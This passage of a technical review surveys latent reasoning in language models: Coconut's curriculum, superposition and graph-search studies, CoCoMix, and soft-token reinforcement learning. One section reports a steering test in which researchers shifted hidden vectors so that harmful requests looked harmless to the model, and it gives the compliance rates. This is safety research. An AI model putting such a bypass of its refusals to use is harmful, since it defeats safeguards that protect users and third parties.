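The ten-point gain falls to about 4 points when Coconut is compared with stepwise internalization, the best method without continuous thoughts, and those two scores come from different research teams. Stepwise internalization reached 30.0%, compared with 21.6% for the curriculum without thoughts. It removes text token by token, which Hao and colleagues think makes training easier. They leave combining continuous thoughts with this finer schedule to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain.

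Coconut is still 8.8 points less accurate than chain of thought. To show that Coconut balances length and accuracy better, the team trained chain-of-thought models that skip the first one, two or three steps, or all of them. These models lost accuracy quickly as the text got shorter, while Coconut lost much less.

### Learning without the curriculum

Without the curriculum, Coconut's accuracy drops to 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly below the model with no reasoning, and to 52.4% on ProntoQA, about what guessing would give. The architecture is the same as in the full system, so passing hidden states forward doesn't help on these tests until the model has learned what to put in them.

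Hao and colleagues conclude that the model "still needs guidance to learn latent reasoning". Ideally, it would discover good thoughts from questions and answers alone, but the answer to a GSM8k problem is about two tokens long, and the error on those tokens has to shape six thoughts at once. The curriculum introduces the first thoughts while most of the solution is still written out, so the model also learns from the error on every remaining step. By the time the text is gone, the early thoughts are already useful. For GSM8k, the instructions in Facebook Research's *Coconut*, the published code, also start from a model that already solves about 40% of validation problems with written steps.

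Training Coconut requires a large set of written solutions split into steps. This limits what Coconut can learn, because people or another model must first be able to solve problems of the same kind in words.

### More thoughts and larger models

If continuous thoughts work like written steps, harder problems should benefit from more of them. On GSM8k, accuracy rose steadily as Hao and colleagues increased c, the number of continuous thoughts replacing each written step, from 0 to 1 to 2. They take this as a sign that the method can scale. At c = 3, however, accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs. The training loss rose sharply when three thoughts were added at once, especially at the start of the final stage. Hao and colleagues propose adding thoughts one at a time.

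*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports no benefit from training Coconut with more thoughts on GSM8k. With 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 thoughts, accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5% with no upward trend, while the speedup fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. Many GSM8k problems need more than three calculations, so extra thoughts could have helped. Accuracy is probably limited by how well training teaches the model to use the thoughts, not by how many it has.

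The gains are also smaller in larger models. Compared with the same models trained without reasoning, Coconut with one thought per step raised GSM8k accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to latent reasoning is harder for models with more extensive training on text, and that introducing it during pretraining may help. The short training schedule could also have limited the gains, since the Llama models had only one epoch at each stage after the first. Stepwise internalization did better on a model of similar size, raising Mistral 7B from 38% to 51% on GSM8k without using any thoughts, though it gained only 3 points on the smaller Phi-3.

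## What continuous thoughts compute

Hao and colleagues claim that a single continuous thought in Coconut can hold several possible next steps at once, and that this lets the model do something like a breadth-first search. Such a search examines every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on, instead of following one route to its end. Their evidence comes from ProsQA.

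### Resuming in text after a few thoughts

Hao and colleagues moved the marker that ends latent mode so that one trained GPT-2 model took between 0 and 6 continuous thoughts before writing the rest of the solution. With more thoughts, the model invented fewer links and less often ended at a category the question hadn't asked about.

In one test problem, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, the model's next sentence has to name one of them, so the probability of each name shows how the model rates that option. "Lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, the model has to name a category one level further on, and it assigned a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", a child of grimpus. The model could not have moved to rorpus if it had already committed to lempus.

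The researchers then added up the probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates for every test problem. After the first thought, the three totals differed clearly, so the second and third candidates had substantial probability. After the second thought, the differences were smaller.

Hao and colleagues also compared each node's probability with its height, which is its distance from a leaf (a node with no outgoing links). The paper defines height as the longest such distance in one place and the shortest in another. Near the leaves, the model assigned high probabilities to correct nodes and low probabilities to incorrect ones. Higher up, the probabilities distinguished them less clearly. The researchers conclude that delaying a choice until the search is closer to the end helps, because the options are easier to evaluate there.

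These results show that after one thought the model often doesn't strongly favor one next step, but they don't show that it is searching through the alternatives. Any predictor that can't determine which of four categories comes next will spread its probability among them, and 0.33 is not far above the 0.25 that an even guess would give. A model that had already computed the final answer could still spread its probability over the intermediate categories. The probabilities also come from the whole model, which can attend to the question again as it writes, so the information needn't come from the thought. Evidence of search would have to show that the vector contains the candidates and that the answer depends on them.

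### One vector for a set of nodes

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer transformer could in principle search this way. Their task is graph reachability. The prompt lists the links of a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and the model has to identify the only destination that can be reached from the start.

Take seven nodes, A to G, with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→G. The start is A and the candidates are E and G. Each node v has an embedding uᵥ of length one, and all the embeddings are at right angles to each other. If V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, the c-th thought in the construction is

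t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ uᵥ, summed over all v in V_c

For this graph, that gives

t₀ = u_A

t₁ = 0.577 · (u_A + u_B + u_C)

t₂ = 0.447 · (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)

Because the embeddings are at right angles, the model can check whether a continuous thought contains a given node by taking the inner product of the thought and the node's embedding. The inner product with t₂ is 0.447 for E and 0 for G.

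The first layer copies each link's source and target onto the marker token that ends the link in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose source it already contains and adds the target. From t₁, this adds D twice, through B and C, and E once. The link F→G gets no attention because F isn't in t₁. The small network after the attention step removes nodes below a threshold and weights the rest equally. At the end, an answer token compares the two candidates and picks E. A model that writes out a single route must choose between B and C first, and if it chooses B, it gets stuck at D.

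This takes as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes tokens, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. ProsQA's graphs average 23 nodes, for which n² is 529, while the shortest route averages fewer than four steps. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

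The construction also needs vectors with many dimensions. It uses three blocks that are each as wide as the vocabulary, because a space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular vectors as it has dimensions. The simplified version of ProsQA in these experiments has 40 tokens, according to *The Illusion of Superposition?*, so 120 dimensions would be enough, plus some for positions. GPT-2's vocabulary would require more than 150,000 dimensions, but its vectors have 768. Zhu and colleagues point out that the blocks could overlap and that nearly perpendicular vectors might be enough, either of which would reduce the number of dimensions needed. In their graphs, every node also has its own token, whereas GPT-2 splits a name such as "lempus" into pieces.

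Small models learn something close to this design. The team trained two-layer transformers from scratch on problems with three or four steps. Coconut solved nearly all of them, compared with about 75% for a model that wrote out its steps and 83% for a twelve-layer model that did the same. The Coconut model's first layer copied the ends of each link, as predicted. When the model produced its first thought, links from reached nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, and other links got 0.04.

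The scores were less even by the fourth thought, when links on the correct route scored 2.23 and all links from reached nodes averaged 0.29. The trained model therefore favours promising routes. The researchers suspected that this came from the training data, which always shows the correct route. But the model developed similar preferences when they trained it on random nodes from the edge of the search instead, and they don't explain why.

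### How training produces superposition

The training data contain one route per problem, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep the others in mind. In a companion paper, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, traced this to a single quantity, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it contains. After one expansion, the score of node v is

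score(v) = λ · [1 if v was already reached, otherwise 0] + λμ · dᵥ

where dᵥ is the number of links into v from reached nodes and λ is 1/√|V_c|. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Starting from μ = 0, training changes μ at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the value of dᵥ for the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of dᵥ over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. So μ grows only while the correct node has more incoming links than this average.

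At the second step of the example, the correct next node, E, has one incoming link from a reached node, while D has two. Raising μ at first makes E more probable, because it takes probability away from nodes that the search can't reach. But it favors D even more, so E's probability eventually falls. Solving d* = F(μ) for this graph gives a μ of about 1.15, at which D is about 1.9 times as probable as E and both nodes stay in the vector. If μ rose to 10, D would be over 300 times as probable and E would effectively disappear.

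The balance depends on the training signal. μ grows without limit if the correct node has the most incoming links. It also does so if the loss rewards the total probability of all reached nodes, because the model can achieve a low loss by putting nearly all the probability on D.

The proof covers a very simplified model. It deals only with the second layer, replaces ordinary attention with a linear version, and assumes that the first layer already copies the links and that earlier thoughts are correct. In an actual two-layer model, which reached 96.2% accuracy, attention to links at the edge of the search rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. The levelling off came after about 125 epochs. Once the model had learned to produce two thoughts, the same pattern appeared in a third and a fourth, which it hadn't yet been trained to produce.

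### Removing the thoughts

Hao and colleagues made their claim about a pretrained GPT-2, however, not a two-layer model trained from scratch. *The Illusion of Superposition?* compares the two cases. Its researchers trained Coconut models on ProsQA, then removed the thoughts and checked which of the two answers the model considered more probable. They did the same with models trained from scratch on the simplified version:

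| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | – | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | – | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | – | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | – | 91.2% | 34.1% |

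The pretrained models can answer without their continuous thoughts. They could still use the thoughts when present, but the thoughts indicate the final answer from the first step on, without passing through the intermediate categories. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then keeps it through the later steps. At 1.7 billion parameters, even the advantage of continuous thoughts over written steps nearly disappears.

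The models trained from scratch clearly depend on their continuous thoughts. The size of the drop in their scores when the thoughts are removed is hard to interpret, because several scores are far below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. Removing the thoughts probably also gives these models an input unlike anything in their training.

The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining rather than depth, since GPT-2 also has twelve layers. A model pretrained to predict the next token narrows its options sharply in its last layers, and Coconut feeds back the vector those layers produce. Models trained from scratch narrow their options much less. Their accuracy also depended more on vector width than on the number of layers, which fits a theory in which every node needs its own direction. The tasks differed too, though, because only the models trained from scratch had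 one token per node.

The same study tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing a mixture with its most probable token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because most of the mixtures already contained little besides one token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about what a 95–5 split between two tokens would give.

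### Steering, swapping and shortcuts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran causal tests on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first reproduced the GPT-2 results closely (34.2% on GSM8k and 96.3% on ProsQA), so their version of Coconut seems sound. They then trained each chat model on ProntoQA, both with written steps and with five continuous thoughts.

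In the steering test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden vectors. They then shifted the vectors just enough to make a harmful request look harmless and checked whether the model complied. Llama 3 8B complied 50% of the time when they shifted the vectors for the written steps and 5% when they shifted the continuous thoughts. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58% and 0%. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 12% and 10%.

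In the swapping test, each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU using the reasoning it had produced for a different question:

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after swap | Accuracy with thoughts, before and after swap | Answers that changed (written / thoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
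| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

Replacing the thoughts with those from another question barely affects accuracy, so they contribute almost nothing specific to these questions. Zhang and colleagues call the thoughts placeholders and Coconut a "pseudo-reasoning mechanism" whose plausible traces conceal its dependence on shortcuts. Their experimental design doesn't support such a general claim. The models had learned to use thoughts only on ProntoQA, an easy test that GPT-2 can solve without them, and nothing in that training taught them to put useful information about MMLU questions or harmful requests into a thought. Swapping written steps may also reduce accuracy more than swapping thoughts because written steps can state an answer outright, which the model then copies.

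Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages shortcuts. They used it to train Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions rearranged so that the correct option was C in about 75% of cases. On a balanced test set, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. In another experiment, they trained a model on HotpotQA questions, each with an added passage that hinted at the correct answer. The model scored nearly 100% with hints, 13% without them, and close to zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without hints scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

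Any model might learn these shortcuts from such biased data, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model that used written steps throughout. They point out that errors from misleading hints jumped from 20% to nearly 100% after the first epoch, when training began to use continuous thoughts, but by then the model had also received twice as much training on the hints. They concede that their explanation of the shortcuts is largely speculative.

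### Exploration against exact computation

Coconut does better than written reasoning steps on ProsQA but worse on GSM8k. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) attributes both results to how firmly the model commits at each step, measured by the probability of the most likely next token (the Symbolic Index). In the Alex example, the probability of the most likely whole category name rises from 0.33 at the first thought to 0.87 at the second.

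A low index leaves room for exploration. Zou and colleagues define an ideal explorer as one that gives all B valid next steps the same probability, and they measure how far a model departs from it:

divergence = Σ (1/B) · log[ (1/B) / p(step) ]

If Alex's other three categories share the remaining probability equally, the divergence is about 0.015. If one category had 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it would be about 2.1. The researchers prove that the divergence has an upper limit for Coconut but grows without limit for written reasoning as the model becomes more certain. The unlimited growth follows almost directly from their assumption that a model that writes its steps is very certain at each one.

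A high index protects exact computation. If a model's hidden state is slightly off but "12" is still the most probable token, the model writes "12", and the next step starts from exactly the right number. A continuous thought passes the error on. If each step adds random noise of variance σ² to each of the d coordinates and stretches existing errors by a factor L, the expected squared error after M steps is

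E‖error‖² = dσ² · (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

After six thoughts, the error is about 10 times that of a single step if L is 1.1, and 6 times if L is 1. If L is 0.5, it never exceeds 1.33 times, so errors build up seriously only in a model that doesn't damp them. Zou and colleagues define L as the most a step can stretch a difference, so the formula should give an upper limit, not an exact value. Their model computes each thought from the previous one alone, whereas Coconut can attend to the question again at every step and may correct itself.

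The mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark results cited for it are poor evidence. The continuous thoughts contribute little to Coconut's 97.0% on ProsQA, so that score can't show that they are good at exploring. On GSM8k, where Coconut's result has been called a catastrophic failure, it scores twice as high as the same model without reasoning. Accumulated errors could explain why it scores lower than written reasoning steps, but so could the difficulty of training the thoughts.

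Zou and colleagues also argue that Coconut's curriculum is mathematically necessary. They say that a model that starts directly with continuous thoughts produces hidden states that don't correspond to valid reasoning steps, and that training on answers alone can't correct this. The curriculum solves the problem by starting from valid written steps. Their argument fits the finding that Coconut falls to guessing level on ProntoQA without the curriculum, but other kinds of guidance can also work. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) examines methods including CODI, which trains its thoughts to match the hidden states of a model that has the written solution, and SIM-CoT, which trains them against the text of each step. Both still learn from written solutions, as Coconut does.

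### Which claims hold, and for which models

Seddik and Fard's audit gives the best evidence that thoughts can contain real reasoning in mathematics. They replaced a model's written reasoning with its continuous thoughts and measured how well this preserved the probabilities of the final words. They used versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that other teams had trained on GSM8k. The CODI and SIM-CoT thoughts recovered most of the effect of the written text, and did better than random vectors or thoughts from another question. These thoughts also indicated whether the model would give different answers to the same question on repeated attempts. Hidden states fed back into models without any such training failed every test. Seddik and Fard didn't audit a trained Coconut model. Also, a vector can record uncertainty about an answer without being part of a search.

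Parallel search is therefore well supported in small transformers trained from scratch on graph problems, where theory, attention patterns and the removal test agree. On ProsQA, the evidence is against it in pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, because they answer just as well without continuous thoughts. Continuous thoughts help GPT-2 on GSM8k, but the gain could come from extra sequential computation along a single path. At 7 to 8 billion parameters there is no good evidence of parallel search, and Coconut's gain on GSM8k was small in Llama 3 8B. The swapping test would be more informative at that size if researchers ran it on the kind of problem the model was trained to solve with continuous thoughts.

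## Continuous concepts in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Coconut learns from written solutions split into steps, and each thought it adds slows training. In two 2025 projects, FAIR trained models with continuous vectors without such solutions. CoCoMix (Continuous Concept Mixing) adds the vectors during pretraining, when a model learns from ordinary text. The other project uses reinforcement learning, which needs only questions and final answers.

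A "concept" in CoCoMix is a feature, such as "website address" or "phone", that software has found in another model's hidden states, whereas a concept in the Large Concept Model is a sentence.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

For *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) took their features from the smallest GPT-2. A hidden state h in its sixth layer has 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. The team therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that other researchers had already trained on GPT-2. Its encoder E turns h into 32,768 numbers, one per feature. The software keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from them:

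c = TopK(E(h)), ĥ = D(c), loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Because the autoencoder can use only 32 features at a time, each one tends to stand for something specific.

Not all active features help to predict the next token. After "The ferry leaves at", a feature for boats might be active, but one for times of day would be more useful for predicting "noon". Tack and colleagues score each feature i by its effect on GPT-2's prediction:

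aᵢ = E(h)ᵢ · ∂ log p(true next token) / ∂cᵢ

The derivative estimates how much a small increase in the feature would raise the log-probability of the true next token. (The paper has a minus sign before the logarithm, which is probably an error because it would favour features that make the true token less likely.) The four features with the highest scores become the labels for that position.

The new model reads the same text. At its fourth or sixth layer, depending on its size, an extra output layer gives each feature a score z and learns to predict the four labels. The total loss is

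L = −log p(next token) + 0.1 · (average cross-entropy over the four labels)

The model then compresses the highest-scoring features into one vector, ĉ = W · TopK(z) + b, and inserts it after the hidden state for that token. The remaining layers process h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. Since the model predicts the features itself, it doesn't need GPT-2 or the autoencoder after training. The method adds one vector per token but no reasoning steps, so the model still has to write out its work on a maths problem.

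### Fewer tokens, more computation

Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. The largest used about 43 billion fewer tokens (21.5%) to reach the same validation perplexity as an ordinary model.

The researchers measure CoCoMix's efficiency in tokens and acknowledge that it uses more computation than ordinary training. In the largest model, 18 of the 24 layers process twice as many vectors, so by a rough count each token takes about 65% more computation. Reaching the same perplexity would then take about 30% more computation in total, not counting what is needed to run GPT-2 to produce the labels.

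In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, they also compared CoCoMix with distillation, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's token probabilities. The accuracy is an average over five tests of everyday reasoning and science, and each cell gives ordinary training, distillation and CoCoMix in that order:

| Model size | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 69M | 25.3 / 25.2 / 24.7 | 42.7 / 42.8 / 42.9 |
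| 386M | 16.3 / 16.4 / 15.9 | 46.8 / 47.0 / 47.5 |
| 1.38B | 14.3 / 14.2 / 13.9 | 48.7 / 49.1 / 49.7 |

The gains are consistent but small. At 1.38 billion parameters, most of the one-point gain over ordinary training comes from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question on which the ordinary model scored exactly 50%. The average gain on the other four tests is half a point. More notably, a 124-million-parameter model could help one eleven times its size. Models trained by distillation fell behind ordinary training partway through, as they overtook their teacher, but CoCoMix models did not fall behind.

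The team tested the parts of the method on the smallest model. Choosing features by their effect on the prediction saved 17.5% of the training tokens compared with choosing the most active ones. Predicting the features without inserting the vector helped a little, and inserting it without training the predictions hardly helped. CoCoMix also did better than a model with a pause token inserted at every position, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more positions to compute in. The new model did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected features. Tack and colleagues suspect that the full state is too noisy.

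They also showed that a user can steer the model by amplifying a feature's score. Given "The best platform for buying tickets is the", the 386-million-parameter model normally continued with "vernacular ticketing system", but it named Ticketmaster.com with the website feature amplified. The paper gives only a handful of examples and no success rate. In one example that failed, the model continued "Latent concept modeling is a" with text about a relational database, even though the phone feature was amplified.

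### Soft tokens

CoCoMix models still choose one token at a time. A soft token avoids that choice during reasoning. If a model gives "noon" a probability of 0.6 and "six" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 · e(noon) + 0.4 · e(six). In general, the input is

h = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. Coconut feeds back the last hidden state itself, whereas a soft token is always a mixture of embeddings that the model already knows. Soft Thinking uses the same mixtures.

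Reinforcement learning has a model try a problem several times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. This doesn't work with plain soft tokens, because the same question always leads to the same sequence of mixtures. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) solve this by adding random Gaussian noise to each one:

h̃ = h + σε

The attempts now differ, and each noisy vector has a probability that the software can calculate:

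log p(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / 2σ² + constant

Training moves the model's output h towards the noisy vector h̃ used in an attempt if that attempt succeeds, and away from h̃ if it does worse than the others.

The model makes 32 attempts at each question. Each attempt gets 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, and the software compares its score with the average of the other 31. If eight attempts are correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted, a correct one scores about 70 points above that average and a wrong one about 23 below. The method doesn't need written solutions to train on. However, the base models had already learned to reason in text, so it doesn't produce reasoning from scratch.

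Coconut has to backpropagate through every thought in turn. Butt and colleagues instead record the noisy vectors while the model attempts a problem, then treat them as fixed inputs, so they can process the whole sequence in one pass when they update the model. They trained with up to 512 soft tokens, compared with Coconut's six thoughts.

### Better training, but not better soft reasoning

The team compared training on written tokens with training on two noisy alternatives. Soft tokens are mixtures of token embeddings plus noise, while "fuzzy" tokens are almost exactly the embedding of the most probable token, plus noise. The results below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and every model wrote ordinary text at test time. Each cell gives three percentages: accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token, average accuracy when it samples tokens at random, and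 pass@32, the share of problems it solves at least once in 32 sampled attempts. The first two are forms of pass@1, accuracy with a single attempt.

| Model and training data | Before training | Written | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8k | 38.0 / 25.2 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 32.4 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 37.2 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 25.2 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 47.8 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 37.3 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 38.9 / 82.2 |
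| Llama 3.2 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 25.2 / 82.0 | 49.6 / 48.1 / 78.1 | 46.5 / 38.6 / 83.3 | 44.7 / 37.9 / 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 44.4 / 31.1 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 19.8 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 33.8 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 34.8 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 25.5 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 57.1 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 55.5 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 52.2 / 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues report that continuous training matches written training on pass@1. This is roughly true for fuzzy tokens when the model picks the most probable token, but soft tokens are 4 to 5 points behind after training on MATH or DeepScaleR, a set of harder problems. With random sampling, written training leads by about 9 to 10 points for Llama on those two datasets.

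The advantage on pass@32 is more consistent, but Llama 3.2 3B already scored 82.0 before any training, so noisy training mostly preserves a variety of solutions that written training reduces. Similarly, training the 8B model on written GSM8k solutions cut its MATH-500 score by more than half, while soft training left its pass@1 almost unchanged and raised pass@32 by 4 points. The team found that written training makes a model much more certain of each next token, and suggests that this overconfidence explains the loss.

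Fuzzy tokens preserve this variety about as well as soft tokens, even though they contain almost no mixture, so the benefit probably comes from the noise rather than from superposition.

Butt and colleagues also tested every trained model with written, fuzzy and soft reasoning. Written reasoning generally worked best, even for models trained on soft tokens, so the best way to use their method is to train with continuous vectors and then have the model write its reasoning as usual. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, also uses mixtures mainly in training and ordinary tokens afterwards.

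### Compared with Coconut

| | Coconut | CoCoMix | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | written solutions split into steps | ordinary text and a smaller model's features | questions and final answers |
| Cost of a training step | one pass per thought, plus one | about 1.65 times ordinary pretraining (rough count) | about the same as reinforcement learning on written tokens |
| Largest model | 8B | 1.38B | 8B |

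Soft-token training takes a lot of computation because each update uses 64 sampled attempts. The runs took 48 to 96 hours on eight GPUs, several times the GPU time of Coconut's GPT-2 runs, though the models were much larger.

Of the three papers with model sizes in the last row, only CoCoMix trained its models from scratch. Coconut gained little on Llama 3 8B, and Butt and colleagues trained their 8B model only on GSM8k.

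### Competition mathematics

Later methods come closer to a fair test of latent reasoning because most of them keep the mixtures at test time. On competition problems, the best of them match written reasoning with one attempt and do slightly better with 32 attempts, but they also stay close to using ordinary tokens.

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that Butt and colleagues put the noise in the wrong place. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so many combinations of tokens give the same vector, and training can't tell which token probabilities deserve credit. They add the noise to the log-probabilities instead:

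gᵢ = log pᵢ + εᵢ, yᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ), input = Σᵢ yᵢ eᵢ

The εᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution, so the probability that token i has the highest g is exactly pᵢ. The method therefore chooses its main token by ordinary sampling but mixes in smaller amounts of the others. At the team's setting of τ = 0.1, a token whose g is only 0.5 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top token's weight, so most mixtures are probably close to a single token.

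In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) move further from the vocabulary by replacing the output layer during reasoning with a smaller one that mixes about 12,000 to 25,000 learned vectors. These vectors start as copies of common token embeddings, but training can change them freely. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 on five mathematics benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. The baseline reasons in written text and is trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

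| Model | Written, GRPO | SofT-GRPO | Koriagin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 61.3 / 82.4 | 61.4 / 85.2 | 57.3 / 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.6 / 55.3 | 32.8 / 57.1 | 26.6 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 73.7 / 88.1 | 73.7 / 90.2 | – |

SofT-GRPO ties with written reasoning on pass@1. Its lead on pass@32 is small, and at 7B most of it comes from solving one extra problem on each of three benchmarks. Koriagin and colleagues claim improvements at every number of attempts, but their 1.5B model does worse on pass@1 than the same model before training (58.1). Their method seems to give up accuracy on single attempts for variety across many.

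*Multiplex Thinking*, by Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), reports a clearer gain in pass@1. At each step, the model samples several tokens independently and combines their embeddings. After reinforcement learning with this method, a 7B model solved 20.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 17.2% for the same model trained on written tokens. Across two model sizes and six benchmarks, the method had the best pass@1 in 11 of 12 cases.

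However, Tang and colleagues limited every answer to 4,096 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 under this limit, but 55.7% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. Many written solutions were probably cut off, so the result shows an advantage when answers must be short. A method that adds noise to soft tokens without training scored 20.3%, which suggests that reinforcement learning on the mixtures contributed little on this benchmark.

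Methods closer to Coconut still trail written reasoning on easier problems. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k and measured accuracies of 61.9% with written equations, 55.5% with CODI, 56.1% with SIM-CoT and 25.5% without reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests that such methods overfit because they imitate one written solution when several would be equally correct. It adds reinforcement learning and reports 4.1% higher accuracy than earlier latent methods on a 1B Llama model.

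None of these studies trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Their highest pass@1 on AIME 2025 is 40.4%, which the 7B model reached with both SofT-GRPO and written reasoning.

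## Joint-embedding prediction and the world-model programme

CoCoMix predicts only a few useful features of another model's hidden states. In 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much broader proposal based on a similar idea. He argued that a machine should predict an abstract summary of what will happen, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and use the predictions to plan.

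### Predicting in order to plan

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a position paper without experiments. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of slides on the paper, quotes its aim of machines that "learn more like animals and humans, that can reason and plan". The central component is a world model. An encoder turns the current situation into an embedding sₜ, and a predictor estimates the next one:

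sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

Here aₜ is an action, and zₜ stands for whatever the machine can't predict. To plan, the machine runs different sequences of actions through the predictor, adds up the cost of the situations each one leads to, and picks the sequence with the lowest total.

A self-driving car boarding a ferry needs to predict whether a lorry will block the ramp, but not the shape of each wave in the harbour. A model trained to predict the next video frame still has to account for the waves because they fill much of the picture, whereas an encoder trained to produce predictable embeddings can ignore them.

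A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns such an encoder together with the predictor. FAIR's I-JEPA, for example, sees an image with some regions hidden and predicts the embeddings of those regions. In the notation of Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, slightly simplified, the loss is

L = E ‖g(f(visible part), position) − sg[f̄(whole input)]‖²

where f is the encoder, g is the predictor and f̄ is a second copy of the encoder. As in the training of latent tokens, sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed.

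### Collapse

This loss has the same trivial solution as SONAR's alignment term. If the encoder gives every input the same vector, the predictions are perfect but the vectors carry no information about the input. SONAR avoids this collapse through its translation task, and the Large Concept Model avoids it because its target vectors do not change during training.

A learned encoder can also collapse because several outcomes are possible. In the earlier ferry example, the best single prediction for the continuations v and −v still had a loss of ‖v‖². That loss can't be reduced with a frozen encoder, but a JEPA can reduce it by changing the encoder. If the encoder halves the length of both vectors, the loss falls to a quarter, and if it maps both continuations to the same point, the loss falls to zero. Merging them is useful when the difference doesn't matter, as with the waves, but harmful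 when it does.

I-JEPA discourages collapse by making f̄ a slow-moving average of f. f̄ moves a small fraction of the way towards f at every step (0.4% in Dinh and Vo's experiments), so the targets change gradually and the encoder can't simply pull them towards its own predictions. This usually works for images but doesn't rule out collapse. SIGReg, a newer method by Balestriero and LeCun, adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out evenly in all directions.

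### How LLM-JEPA works

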